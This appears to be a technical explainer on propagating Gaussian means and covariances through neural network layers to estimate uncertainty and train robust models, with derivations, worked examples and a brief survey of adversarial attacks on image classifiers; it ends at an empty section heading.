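# Propagating Gaussian distributions through neural networks to train robust models

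## What it means to pass a distribution through a network

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, arranged in layers, that turns an input such as an image into an output such as a guess at what the image shows. Each artificial neuron in the network normally computes one number. Distribution propagation instead computes an approximate probability distribution for every neuron, usually a Gaussian, to track how a given amount of noise in the input affects the output. Researchers use the result to judge how far to trust a prediction. Some also use it to train networks, hoping to make them robust, which means that small changes to the input don't change the answer.

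### Layers, losses and Gaussians

*An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (Wright, Nakahira and Moura, 2024) describes a layer as two steps. The layer first takes a list of numbers x and computes y = Wx + b, where the matrix W holds the weights and the vector b holds the biases. Each entry of y, called a pre-activation, is one neuron's weighted sum of the inputs plus its bias. The layer then applies a nonlinear function to each entry of y, and the results become the input of the next layer. The most common nonlinear function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

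The last layer of a classifier produces one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives positive class probabilities that add up to one. Training lowers a loss, a single number that measures how bad the outputs are. For classifiers, the loss is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. The gradient, which consists of the derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, shows which small change to each weight would reduce the loss.

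A random quantity has a mean, its average value, and a variance, its average squared distance from the mean. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The covariance of two quantities measures how much they rise and fall together. A Gaussian is the bell-shaped distribution, and it is fully determined by its mean and variance. A Gaussian over several quantities, written N(μ, Σ), is determined by a vector of means μ and a matrix Σ of variances and covariances. Any weighted sum of jointly Gaussian quantities is also Gaussian, so if the input x is Gaussian, the output of the linear step y = Wx + b is too. Applying the nonlinear function generally produces a distribution that is no longer Gaussian.

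### The problem, and what one ReLU does to a Gaussian

In *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks*, Kuang and Lin (2026) state the problem as characterising the distribution of f(X), given a network f and an input X distributed as N(μ, Σ). In *Uncertainty Quantification via Stable Distribution Propagation*, Petersen, Mishra and colleagues (2024) write the output as f(x + e), where x is a data point and e is random noise, and look for the Gaussian closest to the true output distribution under a chosen measure of distance. The two forms agree when e is Gaussian, but the second makes explicit that each data point has its own output distribution.

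If a Gaussian pre-activation has mean 0 and variance 1, it is negative half the time, and the ReLU then outputs exactly zero. The output therefore has half its probability at zero and the rest spread over positive values as the right half of a bell curve, so it is not Gaussian. Its mean is about 0.40 and its variance about 0.34. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance puts roughly a quarter of its probability below zero, where no ReLU output can fall. If the pre-activation has mean −1 and the same variance, 84% of the output's probability is at zero.

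An ordinary pass through a network can misestimate the average output under noise. In the same example, the ReLU returns 0 for the mean input, 0, but its average output under noise is 0.40. Shekhovtsov, Flach and Busta (2018), in *Feed-forward Uncertainty Propagation in Belief and Neural Networks*, found this gap in a trained LeNet, a small image classifier. They added many samples of Gaussian noise to one image and found that the output for the clean image could be far from the average of the noisy outputs. Propagating a mean and a variance gave a result closer to that average. They also considered a unit meant to respond only when two features are both present. If each feature is present independently with probability one half, the probability that both are present is 0.25. Averaging the unit's response over the four possible cases gives 0.26, whereas feeding it the two probabilities as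 ordinary inputs gives 0.05.

The Gaussian approximation is partly justified at the next layer, where each pre-activation sums many outputs of the layer before. Such sums tend towards a Gaussian under the conditions of the central limit theorem. Wright and colleagues call this a loose justification, and Kuang and Lin built a network in which it fails. One hidden neuron outputs 2 when a standard Gaussian input is positive and 0 otherwise. The next outputs some number α if the hidden value exceeds 3, which never happens, so the true output is always zero. But the hidden value has mean 1 and variance 1, and a Gaussian with those moments exceeds 3 about 2% of the time. The approximation therefore predicts a spread of outputs, and its error grows without limit as α increases. Because this network has a single neuron per layer, its pre-activations don't sum many terms. The example shows that the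 method can fail, but it gives little evidence about the typical error in wide networks.

Kuang and Lin note that computing the output distribution exactly is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that does it quickly for every network. The obvious substitute is Monte Carlo sampling, which runs the network on many noisy copies of the input and measures the spread of the results. The estimate approaches the exact distribution as the number of copies grows, but each copy requires a full pass through the network. Petersen and colleagues add that the estimated covariances and the gradients needed for training get worse for high-dimensional data such as images. Researchers are therefore interested in formulas that carry an approximate distribution from layer to layer in one pass.

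### Where the noise enters

The most direct source of uncertainty is the input. Sensor readings contain errors, and some sensors, such as laser range finders, have a known noise level. *Lightweight Probabilistic Deep Networks* (Gast and Roth, 2018) assumes independent Gaussian noise with the same small standard deviation on every input value, set to 0.01 in the experiments.

Engineers also inject noise into hidden layers on purpose. Dropout, a common training technique, switches neurons off at random by multiplying each one's value by a random 0 or 1. After training, standard practice replaces this random factor with its average, but the resulting output generally differs from the true mean output under dropout. Shekhovtsov and colleagues instead use formulas to propagate the variance of the dropout noise through the network, both during and after training.

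The weights can be random as well. Bayesian neural networks give each weight a distribution that represents the uncertainty left after training. This uncertainty is called epistemic because more data would reduce it, while noise inherent in the data is called aleatoric. The distinction matters for robustness because a network with no uncertainty about its weights can still change its output sharply in response to a noisy pixel. Labels can be noisy too, but that noise is at the output and does not pass through the layers.

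### Random and adversarial perturbations

A random perturbation is a change to the input drawn without regard to the network. An adversarial perturbation is a small change chosen to cause an error. The L2 size of a perturbation is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. Its L-infinity size is the largest change to any single input value. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour photographs, has 3,072 values. Changing each value by 0.01 gives an L-infinity size of 0.01 and an L2 size of about 0.55.

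Small changes to many inputs can add up. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) considers a weighted sum of n inputs whose weights have average magnitude m. An attacker who shifts each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by εmn. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel, so their expected effect is zero and their typical effect grows only with the square root of n.

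From the same linear picture they derived the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It computes the gradient of the loss L with respect to the input, keeps only the signs, and takes one step:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

x_next = Π(x_now + α · sign(∇L(x_now)))

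where α is a smaller step size and Π moves the result back into the allowed region, here all inputs within L-infinity distance ε of the original. The attack usually starts from a random point in that region, and attackers often restart it several times. For sample images Mądry and colleagues ran 100,000 restarts each and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. Their version of adversarial training runs PGD on each batch of data and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed inputs.

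Whether an attack takes one step or many matters for every robustness figure. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) notes that researchers have repeatedly published defences tested on weak attacks, which stronger attacks then broke. Good accuracy under FGSM alone, a one-step attack, is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that when the boundary between classes is flat or only slightly curved, a perturbation in a random direction must be about √d times longer than the shortest adversarial one to change the label, where d is the number of input values. This factor is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. It falls to about 10 if an attacker can search for the best perturbation within a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions.

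Goodfellow and colleagues saw the consequence when training networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised a network's error rate to 89.4%. Training with a random +0.25 or −0.25 added to each pixel left the error on FGSM examples at 86.2%, and training with noise drawn uniformly from −0.25 to 0.25 left it at 90.4%. Training the same kind of network on FGSM examples reduced it to 17.9%.

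Distribution propagation may not protect against attacks, since the e in f(x + e) is random noise. But for a single weighted sum, independent noise with standard deviation σ on each input produces an output standard deviation of σ times the length of the weight vector, and the worst perturbation of L2 size r moves the output by r times that same length. A training method that explicitly shrinks the output variance therefore also shrinks the worst-case change. Experiments are needed to test whether this carries over to deep networks, where the relation holds only near the data point and is only as accurate as the approximation.

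### What distribution propagation is not

Many networks output a variance without propagating a distribution. In a variance head, the last layer has twice the usual number of outputs, half for means and half for variances, while every earlier layer handles plain values. Gast and Roth compared this design with full propagation. The variance head's loss divides each squared error by the predicted variance and adds the logarithm of that variance, so the network can lower its loss by predicting a large variance wherever it tends to be wrong. The resulting variance is a learned estimate of error, whereas a propagating network computes its variance from the input noise and the weights, with the noise level as the only extra parameter.

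Adding noise e to an input x and running the network f once gives a single sample of f(x + e). Each neuron has one value and no measure of spread, so this does not propagate a distribution. Noise augmentation, which is ordinary training on noisy copies of the data, consists of such samples.

Interval bounds give the lowest and highest possible value of each neuron. If 100 inputs can each move by up to 0.1 and all the weights equal 1, the interval must cover changes in the sum of up to 10 in either direction. Independent errors spread evenly over the same range give the sum a standard deviation of only about 0.58. The interval overstates the likely effect of random noise, but it can be used to prove that no allowed perturbation changes the prediction, which is one way to obtain a certified radius. A Gaussian has no outer limits, so it gives only probabilities.

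Despite its name, the method in *Gaussian Neural Networks* (Kuhn and Heusinger-Heß, 2026) passes activities forward as ordinary values, not as distributions. It gives each hidden neuron a learned mean μ and variance σ² that describe which activity to expect of it. An additional loss term, ½[(μ − a)²/σ² + ln σ²], penalises an activity a that is far from μ, and the user can discard the additional parameters after training. In one variant, each layer's variances depend on those of the previous layer, but through separate learned matrices rather than the weights that carry the signal, so they do not track the effect of input noise. The method samples noise and adds it to the activities only when the user wants an uncertainty estimate. The variant that needs less computation matched or beat a plain network on all ten datasets, by 0.002 or less in accuracy on the five classification tasks. Kuhn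 and Heusinger-Heß ran no tests with noisy or adversarial inputs, so their results provide no evidence about robustness.

### From belief networks to image classifiers

These calculations predate their current use. In *Variational Learning in Nonlinear Gaussian Belief Networks*, Frey and Hinton (1999) worked on generative models, which explain data such as images by hidden causes. They passed Gaussian variables through several nonlinear functions and derived the mean and variance of the output of a rectified unit, now called a ReLU. *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2026) credits them with the first closed-form expressions. In 2011, Astudillo and Neto brought uncertainty propagation into neural networks for speech recognition. Related rules then appeared in fast dropout, which replaced the sampling of dropout noise with a Gaussian approximation,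 and in probabilistic backpropagation, which Hernández-Lobato and Adams introduced in 2015 to learn distributions over weights. Jin and colleagues applied Gaussian activations to image classifiers and reported better accuracy on adversarial inputs. In 2018, Gast and Roth developed a general method for supervised networks that keeps the architecture, replaces each layer with a version that takes and returns a mean and a variance per neuron, and trains the whole network by gradient descent. They also reported greater robustness to adversarial examples, which they tested with an FGSM attack.

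## Matching the mean and variance at each layer

The method that Gast and Roth developed is a form of diagonal propagation: it keeps a mean and a variance for each neuron and ignores correlations. A forward pass has four steps:

1. Give each input its measured value as the mean and the assumed noise level as the variance. With pixel noise of standard deviation 0.01, every pixel starts with a variance of 0.0001.
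2. At a linear step, compute the mean and variance of each pre-activation.
3. At a nonlinear function, treat each pre-activation as Gaussian and compute the mean and variance of the function's output.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to the last layer, which produces a mean and a variance for every output.

### Why these two numbers

The choice of mean and variance follows from a standard measure of error, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a true distribution p and an approximation q, it is the average of log(p/q) over values drawn from p. If q is a Gaussian with mean m and variance v, the only part that depends on m and v is the average of

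½ log(2πv) + (x − m)² / (2v)

Setting the derivatives with respect to m and v to zero makes m the true mean and v the true variance. The closest Gaussian in this sense therefore matches both moments, which gives moment matching its name. For several variables, Shekhovtsov and colleagues prove that the closest approximation that treats them as independent keeps each variable's distribution and drops only the dependence between them.

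If the true distribution has two separate peaks, the matched Gaussian spreads over both and may put most of its probability in the gap between them. The procedure is also greedy, as Gast and Roth point out. Each layer gets the best fit given the approximations made in earlier layers, which does not guarantee the best fit for the whole network.

### The linear step

The mean of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the means. Multiplying a quantity by w multiplies its variance by w², and the variances of independent quantities add up. If the inputs have means m_j and variances v_j, pre-activation i therefore has

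mean_i = Σ_j W_ij m_j + b_i

variance_i = Σ_j W_ij² v_j

The bias shifts the mean but doesn't change the variance. A convolution, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, follows the same rule. Shekhovtsov and colleagues give two lines of code for it, one that convolves the means with the weights and one that convolves the variances with the squared weights.

The exact variance also contains a covariance term for every pair of inputs, which diagonal propagation sets to zero. This is correct at the first layer if the pixel noise is independent, but generally wrong at later layers, because neurons with the same input pixels share their noise. Shekhovtsov and colleagues defend the assumption for untrained networks. They argue that the outputs of a linear step are uncorrelated when the neurons' weight vectors are orthogonal, and that random vectors with many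 entries are nearly orthogonal. There is no reason to expect the weight vectors to stay nearly orthogonal during training.

### Deriving the ReLU formulas

The pre-activation can be written as m + sZ, where m is its mean, s is its standard deviation, and Z is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Let φ be the density of Z, let Φ(t) be the probability that Z is below t, and let a = m/s. The ReLU outputs m + sZ when Z is above −a and zero otherwise, so its mean output is the integral of (m + sz)φ(z) from −a to infinity.

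The first term gives m times the probability that Z exceeds −a, which by symmetry is Φ(a). For the second term, the derivative of φ(z) is −zφ(z), so the integral of zφ(z) from −a upwards is φ(a). Together they give

mean = mΦ(a) + sφ(a)

The second moment is the average of the squared output. Expanding (m + sz)² produces three integrals. The first is m²Φ(a) and the second is 2msφ(a). Integration by parts turns the integral of z²φ(z) into Φ(a) − aφ(a), so the third is s²Φ(a) − msφ(a). Their sum is

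second moment = (m² + s²)Φ(a) + msφ(a)

and the variance is the second moment minus the square of the mean. When m is many standard deviations above zero, the formulas return m and s² unchanged. When it is far below zero, both results approach zero. Gast and Roth print the second moment with m in place of m², a slip that anyone copying the formula should correct.

Rounding errors in the subtraction at the end can make a tiny variance negative, so Gast and Roth add 0.0001 to every variance in every layer. This constant is as large as the variance they assume for the input noise, so part of the uncertainty in their networks comes from the constant itself.

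The output variance equals s² times a function of a alone. Shekhovtsov and colleagues approximate this function with a logistic curve, 1/(1 + exp(−a/0.3729)), which is never negative. They describe the fit as good, but the curve overestimates the output variance of neurons close to the ReLU's threshold. It gives 0.5 at a = 0, where the exact value is 0.34, and 0.79 at a = 0.5, where the exact value is 0.55.

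### Where the Gaussian assumption matters

The output of a ReLU is far from Gaussian, but the formulas for the next linear step use only means and variances and hold for any distribution. The formula for the next ReLU, however, assumes that the new pre-activation is Gaussian.

The central limit theorem supports approximating a pre-activation as Gaussian when it sums many terms, none of them dominates, and they are nearly independent. A neuron with hundreds of inputs and weights of similar size meets the first two conditions. Shekhovtsov and colleagues plot the density of a weighted sum of random zeros and ones plus one bell-shaped noise term. With two zero-or-one variables the density has two peaks, and it quickly approaches a Gaussian as the number of variables rises to ten.

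The theorem gives little support for the Gaussian approximation when a neuron has a few large weights or when its inputs rise and fall together. Adding a hundred copies of one skewed variable, for example, produces the same skewed shape on a larger scale. Wright and colleagues mention a second justification, the principle of maximum entropy. Among all distributions with a given mean and variance, the Gaussian requires the fewest assumptions beyond those two numbers. This is a reason to choose a Gaussian when nothing else is available, but it doesn't make the Gaussian accurate.

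### Two neurons followed through two layers

Suppose two neurons, A and B, receive separate noisy inputs, so their pre-activations are independent. Both pre-activations have a standard deviation of 1, with means of 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B.

For A, Φ(0.5) is 0.691 and φ(0.5) is 0.352. The output mean is 0.5 × 0.691 + 0.352 = 0.698. The second moment is 1.25 × 0.691 + 0.5 × 0.352 = 1.040, and subtracting 0.698² leaves a variance of 0.553. The same steps give B a mean of 0.198 and a variance of 0.171. An ordinary forward pass returns 0.5 for A and 0 for B.

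A neuron in the second layer adds the two outputs and a bias of −0.7. Its pre-activation has mean 0.698 + 0.198 − 0.7 = 0.196 and variance 0.553 + 0.171 = 0.724. The ordinary pass gives −0.2, which the second ReLU turns into zero.

| | Ordinary pass | Propagated mean | Propagated variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A after the ReLU | 0.5 | 0.698 | 0.553 |
| Neuron B after the ReLU | 0 | 0.198 | 0.171 |
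| Second-layer pre-activation | −0.2 | 0.196 | 0.724 |
| Second-layer output | 0 | 0.446 | 0.316 |

Everything in the table is exact except the propagated values in the last row, where the formula treats a sum of only two rectified variables as Gaussian. Integrating over the true distribution gives a mean of 0.439 and a variance of 0.42. The propagated mean is off by less than 2%, while the ordinary pass misses the output altogether. The propagated variance is a quarter too small. The true pre-activation is never below −0.7 and has a long positive tail, but the Gaussian that replaces it is symmetric.

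### Other layers

The ReLU is unusually convenient. The table below shows which other layers have exact formulas, assuming that their inputs are Gaussian.

| Layer | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution, average pooling | Exact | Exact if the inputs are uncorrelated |
| Leaky ReLU, GELU | Exact | Exact |
| Maximum of two independent inputs | Exact | Exact |
| Maximum of three or more inputs | Approximate | Approximate |
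| Sigmoid, tanh | Approximate | Approximate |
| Batch normalisation with fixed statistics | Exact | Exact |
| Layer normalisation | Approximate | Approximate |
| Softmax | Approximate or sampled | Usually not computed |

**Leaky ReLU.** A leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small number c instead of setting them to zero. Gast and Roth write it as ReLU(x) − c·ReLU(−x) and apply the ReLU formulas to ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) separately. One of these two terms is always zero, so their product is zero and their covariance is minus the product of their means. The output variance is therefore Var[ReLU(x)] + c²·Var[ReLU(−x)] + 2c·E[ReLU(x)]·E[ReLU(−x)].

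The GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU common in language models, multiplies its input x by Φ(x). Wright and colleagues derived its mean:

mean = mΦ(m/r) + (s²/r)φ(m/r), where r = √(1 + s²)

For m = 0.5 and s = 1, the GELU's mean output is 0.584, while the ordinary pass gives 0.346. Earlier work could express the variance only as an infinite series, which a program has to truncate. Kuang and Lin later found a closed form that uses the distribution function of two correlated Gaussians. They then recovered the ReLU's formulas as a limit, since a GELU approaches a ReLU as its bend gets sharper.

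**Max-pooling.** This layer outputs the largest value in a small patch of neurons. The maximum of two quantities equals X₂ + ReLU(X₁ − X₂), so the ReLU calculation carries over. If the two are independent with means m₁ and m₂ and variances v₁ and v₂, the mean of the maximum is

m₂ + t(aΦ(a) + φ(a)), where t = √(v₁ + v₂) and a = (m₁ − m₂)/t

For a larger patch, Gast and Roth treat this maximum as Gaussian and compare it with the next one, first along the rows and then down the columns. Jin and colleagues had taken the neurons in order of their means, which reduces the error, but Gast and Roth found that the order did not significantly affect performance.

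Repeated pairing can work well. For four independent neurons with mean 0 and variance 1, it gives the maximum a mean of 1.030 and a variance of 0.465, compared with exact values of 1.029 and 0.492. An ordinary pass gives 0. Real patches are less favourable because neighbouring neurons read overlapping pixels, so their noise is correlated. The pooling layer also often comes straight after a ReLU, with no sum in between, so the central limit theorem does not justify treating its inputs as Gaussian.

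**Sigmoid.** The sigmoid function, S(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), has no closed-form mean under Gaussian input. Shekhovtsov and colleagues approximate it by noting that S(x) is itself a probability, namely the chance that a random variable L with a logistic distribution falls below x. The average of S(X) is therefore the chance that X − L is positive. L has mean 0 and variance π²/3, about 3.29, so X − L has mean m and variance s² + 3.29. Treating X − L as Gaussian gives Φ(m/√(s² + 3.29)). Treating it as logistic gives

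S(m / √(1 + s²/3.29))

which is the ordinary sigmoid with a shrunken input. With m = 2 and s = 2, the ordinary pass returns 0.88, and the two approximations return 0.77 and 0.79.

The variance needs a separate approximation. Shekhovtsov and colleagues chose a formula that is correct at m = 0 when the noise is very small or very large. In between, its standard deviation is off by at most 14% when m = 0, and by up to 26% for other means when s is at most 1. The same approximations apply to tanh, because tanh(x) = 2S(2x) − 1.

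**Normalisation.** During training, batch normalisation subtracts the average of each neuron's values over the current batch of examples and divides by their standard deviation. After training it uses fixed statistics, so it is a linear step that multiplies the variance by the square of a constant. Shekhovtsov and colleagues also used propagation to replace the batch statistics. They propagated the mean and variance of the whole training set, instead of one image and its noise, to estimate the mean and variance at each layer. The estimates were accurate enough to set up a network for training, but the replacement did not improve accuracy on new data as batch normalisation does.

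Layer normalisation, which transformers use, is harder because it divides by the spread of the neurons' values within a single example, and noise changes that spread. In *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning*, Wieczorek and colleagues replace the squared spread with its expected value, which makes the layer linear. For D neurons, this expected value is the squared spread of the means plus (1 − 1/D) times the average noise variance. If the means have a squared spread of 1 and the average noise variance is 2.5, the divisor rises from 1 to about 1.87, so the output means shrink to roughly half those of an ordinary pass. On synthetic data with about these values, the results closely matched those from 4,000 random samples.

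**Softmax.** The average of the softmax over noisy logits has no known closed form, and Kuang and Lin list it as an open problem. One option is to put the mean logits through the ordinary softmax and discard the variances. Shekhovtsov and colleagues instead extend their sigmoid argument. The softmax probability of a class is the chance that its logit is the largest after independent noise of a particular shape, called Gumbel noise, has entered every logit. The difference between two such noise terms has a logistic distribution, so each pair of classes looks like the sigmoid problem. For a class y, this leads to the score

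1 / Σ_k exp((m_k − m_y) / √(1 + (v_k + v_y)/3.29))

with the scores then rescaled to add up to one. Computing gradients through this formula was slow, so for training they used a cheaper one, the ordinary softmax of m_k/√(1 + v_k/3.29).

When two classes have logits with means of 2 and 0 and a variance of 4 each, the ordinary softmax gives the first class a probability of 0.88, the pairwise formula gives 0.75, and the lower-compute formula gives 0.79. On a LeNet whose input noise had variance 0.1, the KL divergence from the class probabilities estimated by sampling was 5.09 for an ordinary forward pass, 0.07 for propagation with the lower-compute formula, and 0.03 with the pairwise formula.

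The formula that needs less computation can rank two classes in the wrong order, which these averages don't show. It shrinks a logit with mean 2 and variance 20 to 0.75, below a logit of 1.5 with no variance, even though the first logit exceeds the second more than half the time. With two classes, the pairwise formula always gives the higher probability to the class with the higher mean.

At the output, sampling is a practical alternative. The network has already computed a Gaussian for the logits, so Wieczorek and colleagues draw many samples from it and average their softmax values, which takes almost no extra compute. They can't do the same inside a transformer, where a softmax in every layer produces the attention weights that determine how much each part of the input draws on every other part. There they follow earlier work, computing the attention weights from the means alone and treating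 them as fixed. The propagated variance then omits any uncertainty in these weights.

### Why the means drift from an ordinary pass

In the two-neuron example, noise raised the mean output of both A and B by 0.198. A ReLU's mean output under noise is never below its output for the mean input, because the function bends upwards: noise that pushes the input up raises the output by at least as much as equal noise in the other direction lowers it. The size of the increase is

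s(φ(a) − |a|Φ(−|a|))

For a ReLU, the drift in the mean is largest at m = 0, where it equals 0.40s, and falls to under 0.01s when the mean is two standard deviations from zero, so neurons near their threshold cause nearly all of the drift. For a smooth function g and small noise, the drift is about ½g″(m)s², half the curvature times the variance. Halving s therefore cuts the drift to a quarter for a smooth function, but only to a half at a ReLU's corner. Linearisation replaces the function with a straight line, which has no curvature, so it gives the same means as an ordinary forward pass.

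The effect of the noise on the next layer depends on the weights. A second-layer neuron that subtracts B from A receives a mean of 0.5 with or without noise, because the two increases cancel. A neuron that adds them receives a mean of 0.896 with noise, compared with 0.5 without it. In a deep network, some of these changes cancel and others accumulate.

If the input really contains the assumed noise, the drift brings the computed mean closer to the network's true average output. But ordinary training fits the weights and biases to the values of an ordinary pass, so if the input is clean, the drift moves every later layer away from the values it was trained on. Even when the noise is real, a variance error caused by ignoring correlations spreads into the means, and from there into the prediction, because the mean after each ReLU depends on the variance before it.

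Wieczorek and colleagues tested this on six image and image-question benchmarks, using networks whose noise came from uncertain weights. To measure how well each method's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, they let the network withhold its least confident answers and averaged the error rate over all levels of withholding, so lower scores are better. Linearisation, which leaves the means unchanged, scored 6.39. The formulas that shift the means scored slightly worse, at 6.46, and both methods had an accuracy of 78.4%. The researchers then multiplied the variance by a learned factor before activation functions and normalisation layers, where an error in the variance would cause an error in the mean. They fitted these factors on held-out data without changing the weights. The score improved to 6.20 and accuracy rose to 78.8%. Shifting the means therefore helped only after this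 correction, although the differences are small.

The other remedy is to train with propagation from the start, so that the weights adapt to the shifted means. Gast and Roth did this with FlowNet, a network that estimates how each pixel moves between two video frames. On clean frames from Sintel, an animated film used as a benchmark, the propagating version had an average error of 4.39 pixels, compared with 4.58 for the ordinary version. It was slower, processing 38 frames per second instead of 106, because every layer handles twice as many numbers and the formulas are more complex.

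The results for classifiers were less favourable. On CIFAR-10, propagation with a cross-entropy loss reached about 89.2% accuracy, against 90.6% for the ordinary network. Much of that gap seems to come from the output layer. A network with only a variance head, trained through the same approximate softmax, reached 89.6%, and its 0.4-point lead over the propagating network could be chance on 10,000 test images. Replacing the softmax and its loss with a Dirichlet output, which describes a distribution over class probabilities, raised the propagating network's accuracy to 91.5%.

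## Correlations between neurons and error that grows with depth

With the covariances that diagonal propagation drops, the exact variance of a pre-activation is

variance_i = Σ_j Σ_k W_ij W_ik C_jk

Here C_jk is the covariance of inputs j and k, and C_jj is the variance of input j. For a neuron with 100 inputs, this sum has 10,000 terms, and the diagonal rule keeps only the 100 where j = k.

### What the missing terms are worth

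Kuang and Lin give a simple case in which the diagonal rule fails. Suppose 100 neurons all carry the same variable, with variance 1, and a neuron in the next layer averages them. The average is the variable itself, so its variance is 1. The diagonal rule treats the copies as independent, multiplies each variance by (1/100)², and adds the results to get 0.01. A neuron that subtracts one copy from another always outputs zero, but the diagonal rule gives it a variance of 2. The rule underestimates the variance when a neuron adds inputs that rise and fall together, and overestimates it when a neuron takes their difference.

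Weak correlations matter too. If the 100 inputs have variance 1 and each pair has a correlation of only 0.1, the variance of their average is 0.109, about eleven times the diagonal result. The difference comes from adding up 9,900 small covariances.

Correlations are unavoidable when a layer has many more neurons than the network has inputs. With four inputs and 100 neurons in the first layer, the variation in all 100 pre-activations comes from only four noise sources.

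Petersen and colleagues measured the error from ignoring correlations in networks of this shape, with four ReLU layers and three outputs. They trained the networks on Iris, a small dataset for predicting a flower's species from four measurements, and estimated the true output distribution from a million noisy samples. With an input standard deviation of 0.1, diagonal moment matching gave output standard deviations between 2.1% and 3.7% of the true values. Full-covariance propagation, using an approximate formula from 2019 described below, gave about 99%.

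Training is the likely cause of this one-sided error. To tell species apart, a network has to add up hidden features that respond to the same measurements, which gives many covariance terms the same sign. If the weights were random and independent with mean zero, the product W_ij W_ik would be positive as often as negative, and the covariance terms would average out to zero over many neurons. Shekhovtsov and colleagues' argument that correlations stay small is about untrained networks, so it doesn't conflict with this result.

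A large error in the variance need not cause a large error in the predicted class. Petersen and colleagues also tested ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on 500 CIFAR-10 images. They compared the predicted probability of each class under pixel noise with the class frequencies in 5,000 noisy copies. At a noise level of 0.01, the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in probability that two distributions assign to any event, was 0.021 for diagonal moment matching. It was 0.003 for diagonal linearisation, which drops the same correlations but leaves the means of an ordinary pass unchanged, so most of the error at this noise level came from shifted means. At a noise level of 0.1, the two diagonal methods had distances of 0.044 and 0.049, and linearisation with covariances had a distance of 0.037.

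### The covariance of two rectified Gaussians

Full-covariance propagation replaces the variances with a covariance matrix Σ. The linear step remains exact and turns Σ into WΣWᵀ, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged. The ReLU step is harder because it needs the covariance of every pair of outputs. For two pre-activations with means m₁ and m₂, standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and correlation ρ, let a₁ = m₁/s₁ and a₂ = m₂/s₂ as before. The product of the two outputs is non-zero only when both pre-activations are positive, so its average is an integral over one quarter of the plane. Polar coordinates solve this integral if both means are zero, but they rarely are in a real network.

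Anqi Wu, Sebastian Nowozin and colleagues published an approximation of the covariance in *Deterministic Variational Inference for Robust Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019), which they used to train networks with random weights. Kuang and Lin describe it as an expansion around two limiting cases, means of zero and infinitely large means. Wright and colleagues checked it numerically for two pre-activations with variance 1 and correlation 0.5, varying both means from −5 to 5. The largest error was 0.116, where the covariance itself ranges from 0 to 0.5.

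Wright and colleagues derived a series that can reach any desired precision:

covariance = Σ_k (ρᵏ/k!) · D₁ₖ · D₂ₖ, for k = 1, 2, 3, …

where D₁ₖ is s₁ᵏ times the k-th derivative of the first neuron's mean output with respect to m₁, and D₂ₖ is the same for the second neuron. A ReLU's mean output is mΦ(a) + sφ(a). Its first derivative is Φ(a) and its second is φ(a)/s, so the series begins

ρs₁s₂Φ(a₁)Φ(a₂) + ½ρ²s₁s₂φ(a₁)φ(a₂) + …

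In the first term, Φ(a) is the probability that a neuron is active, meaning that its pre-activation is positive. To a first approximation, the ReLUs multiply the covariance by each of the two neurons' probabilities of being active.

Neurons A and B from the earlier two-layer example show how fast the series converges. Suppose their pre-activations, with means of 0.5 and −0.5, now have a correlation of 0.5 instead of zero. The first term gives an output covariance of 0.107, and adding the second gives 0.122, which is correct to three decimals. The sum of the two outputs then has a variance of 0.553 + 0.171 + 2 × 0.122 = 0.97, and their difference has a variance of 0.48. The diagonal rule gives 0.72 for both.

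In the same test as for the 2019 formula, the largest error was 0.020 with one term of the series and 0.0004 with four. The series also works for other functions that act on each neuron separately, such as the GELU, if there is a formula for the mean output. It needs more terms as the correlation approaches 1 or −1.

In January 2026, two groups published closed forms without a series. One is by Thompson and McCrory (2026), in *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons*, and the other is by Kuang and Lin. For the ReLU, both arrive at the same average product of the two outputs:

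(m₁m₂ + ρs₁s₂)Φ₂ + m₂s₁φ(a₁)Φ(b₂) + m₁s₂φ(a₂)Φ(b₁) + s₁s₂(1 − ρ²)φ₂

Φ₂ is the probability that both pre-activations are positive, and φ₂ is the joint density of two standard Gaussians with correlation ρ at the point (a₁, a₂). The other two symbols are b₁ = (a₁ − ρa₂)/√(1 − ρ²) and b₂ = (a₂ − ρa₁)/√(1 − ρ²). Subtracting the product of the two mean outputs from the expected product of the outputs gives the covariance.

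Thompson and McCrory derived the formula from an existing statistical expression for the average product of two Gaussians given that both exceed a threshold. They set the threshold to zero and multiplied by Φ₂, the probability that both Gaussians exceed it. Kuang and Lin note that Muthén's 1990 work on censored Gaussians offers another derivation. Φ₂ has no elementary formula, so "exact" here still involves some numerical integration. Kuang and Lin reduce Φ₂ to a one-dimensional integral and evaluate it numerically using ten points.

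For a network with a single hidden ReLU layer and a linear output, the formula gives the exact mean and variance of the output. Thompson and McCrory tested it on a network with 12 hidden neurons that estimates the health of lithium-ion cells from two inputs. Over 40 test cells, the typical gap between the formula's variance and a sampled estimate fell from 0.0003 with 1,000 samples to 0.00001 with a million. The gap shrank in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples, as sampling error does, whereas an error in the formula would have made it level off.

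### Residual layers and the 2026 tests

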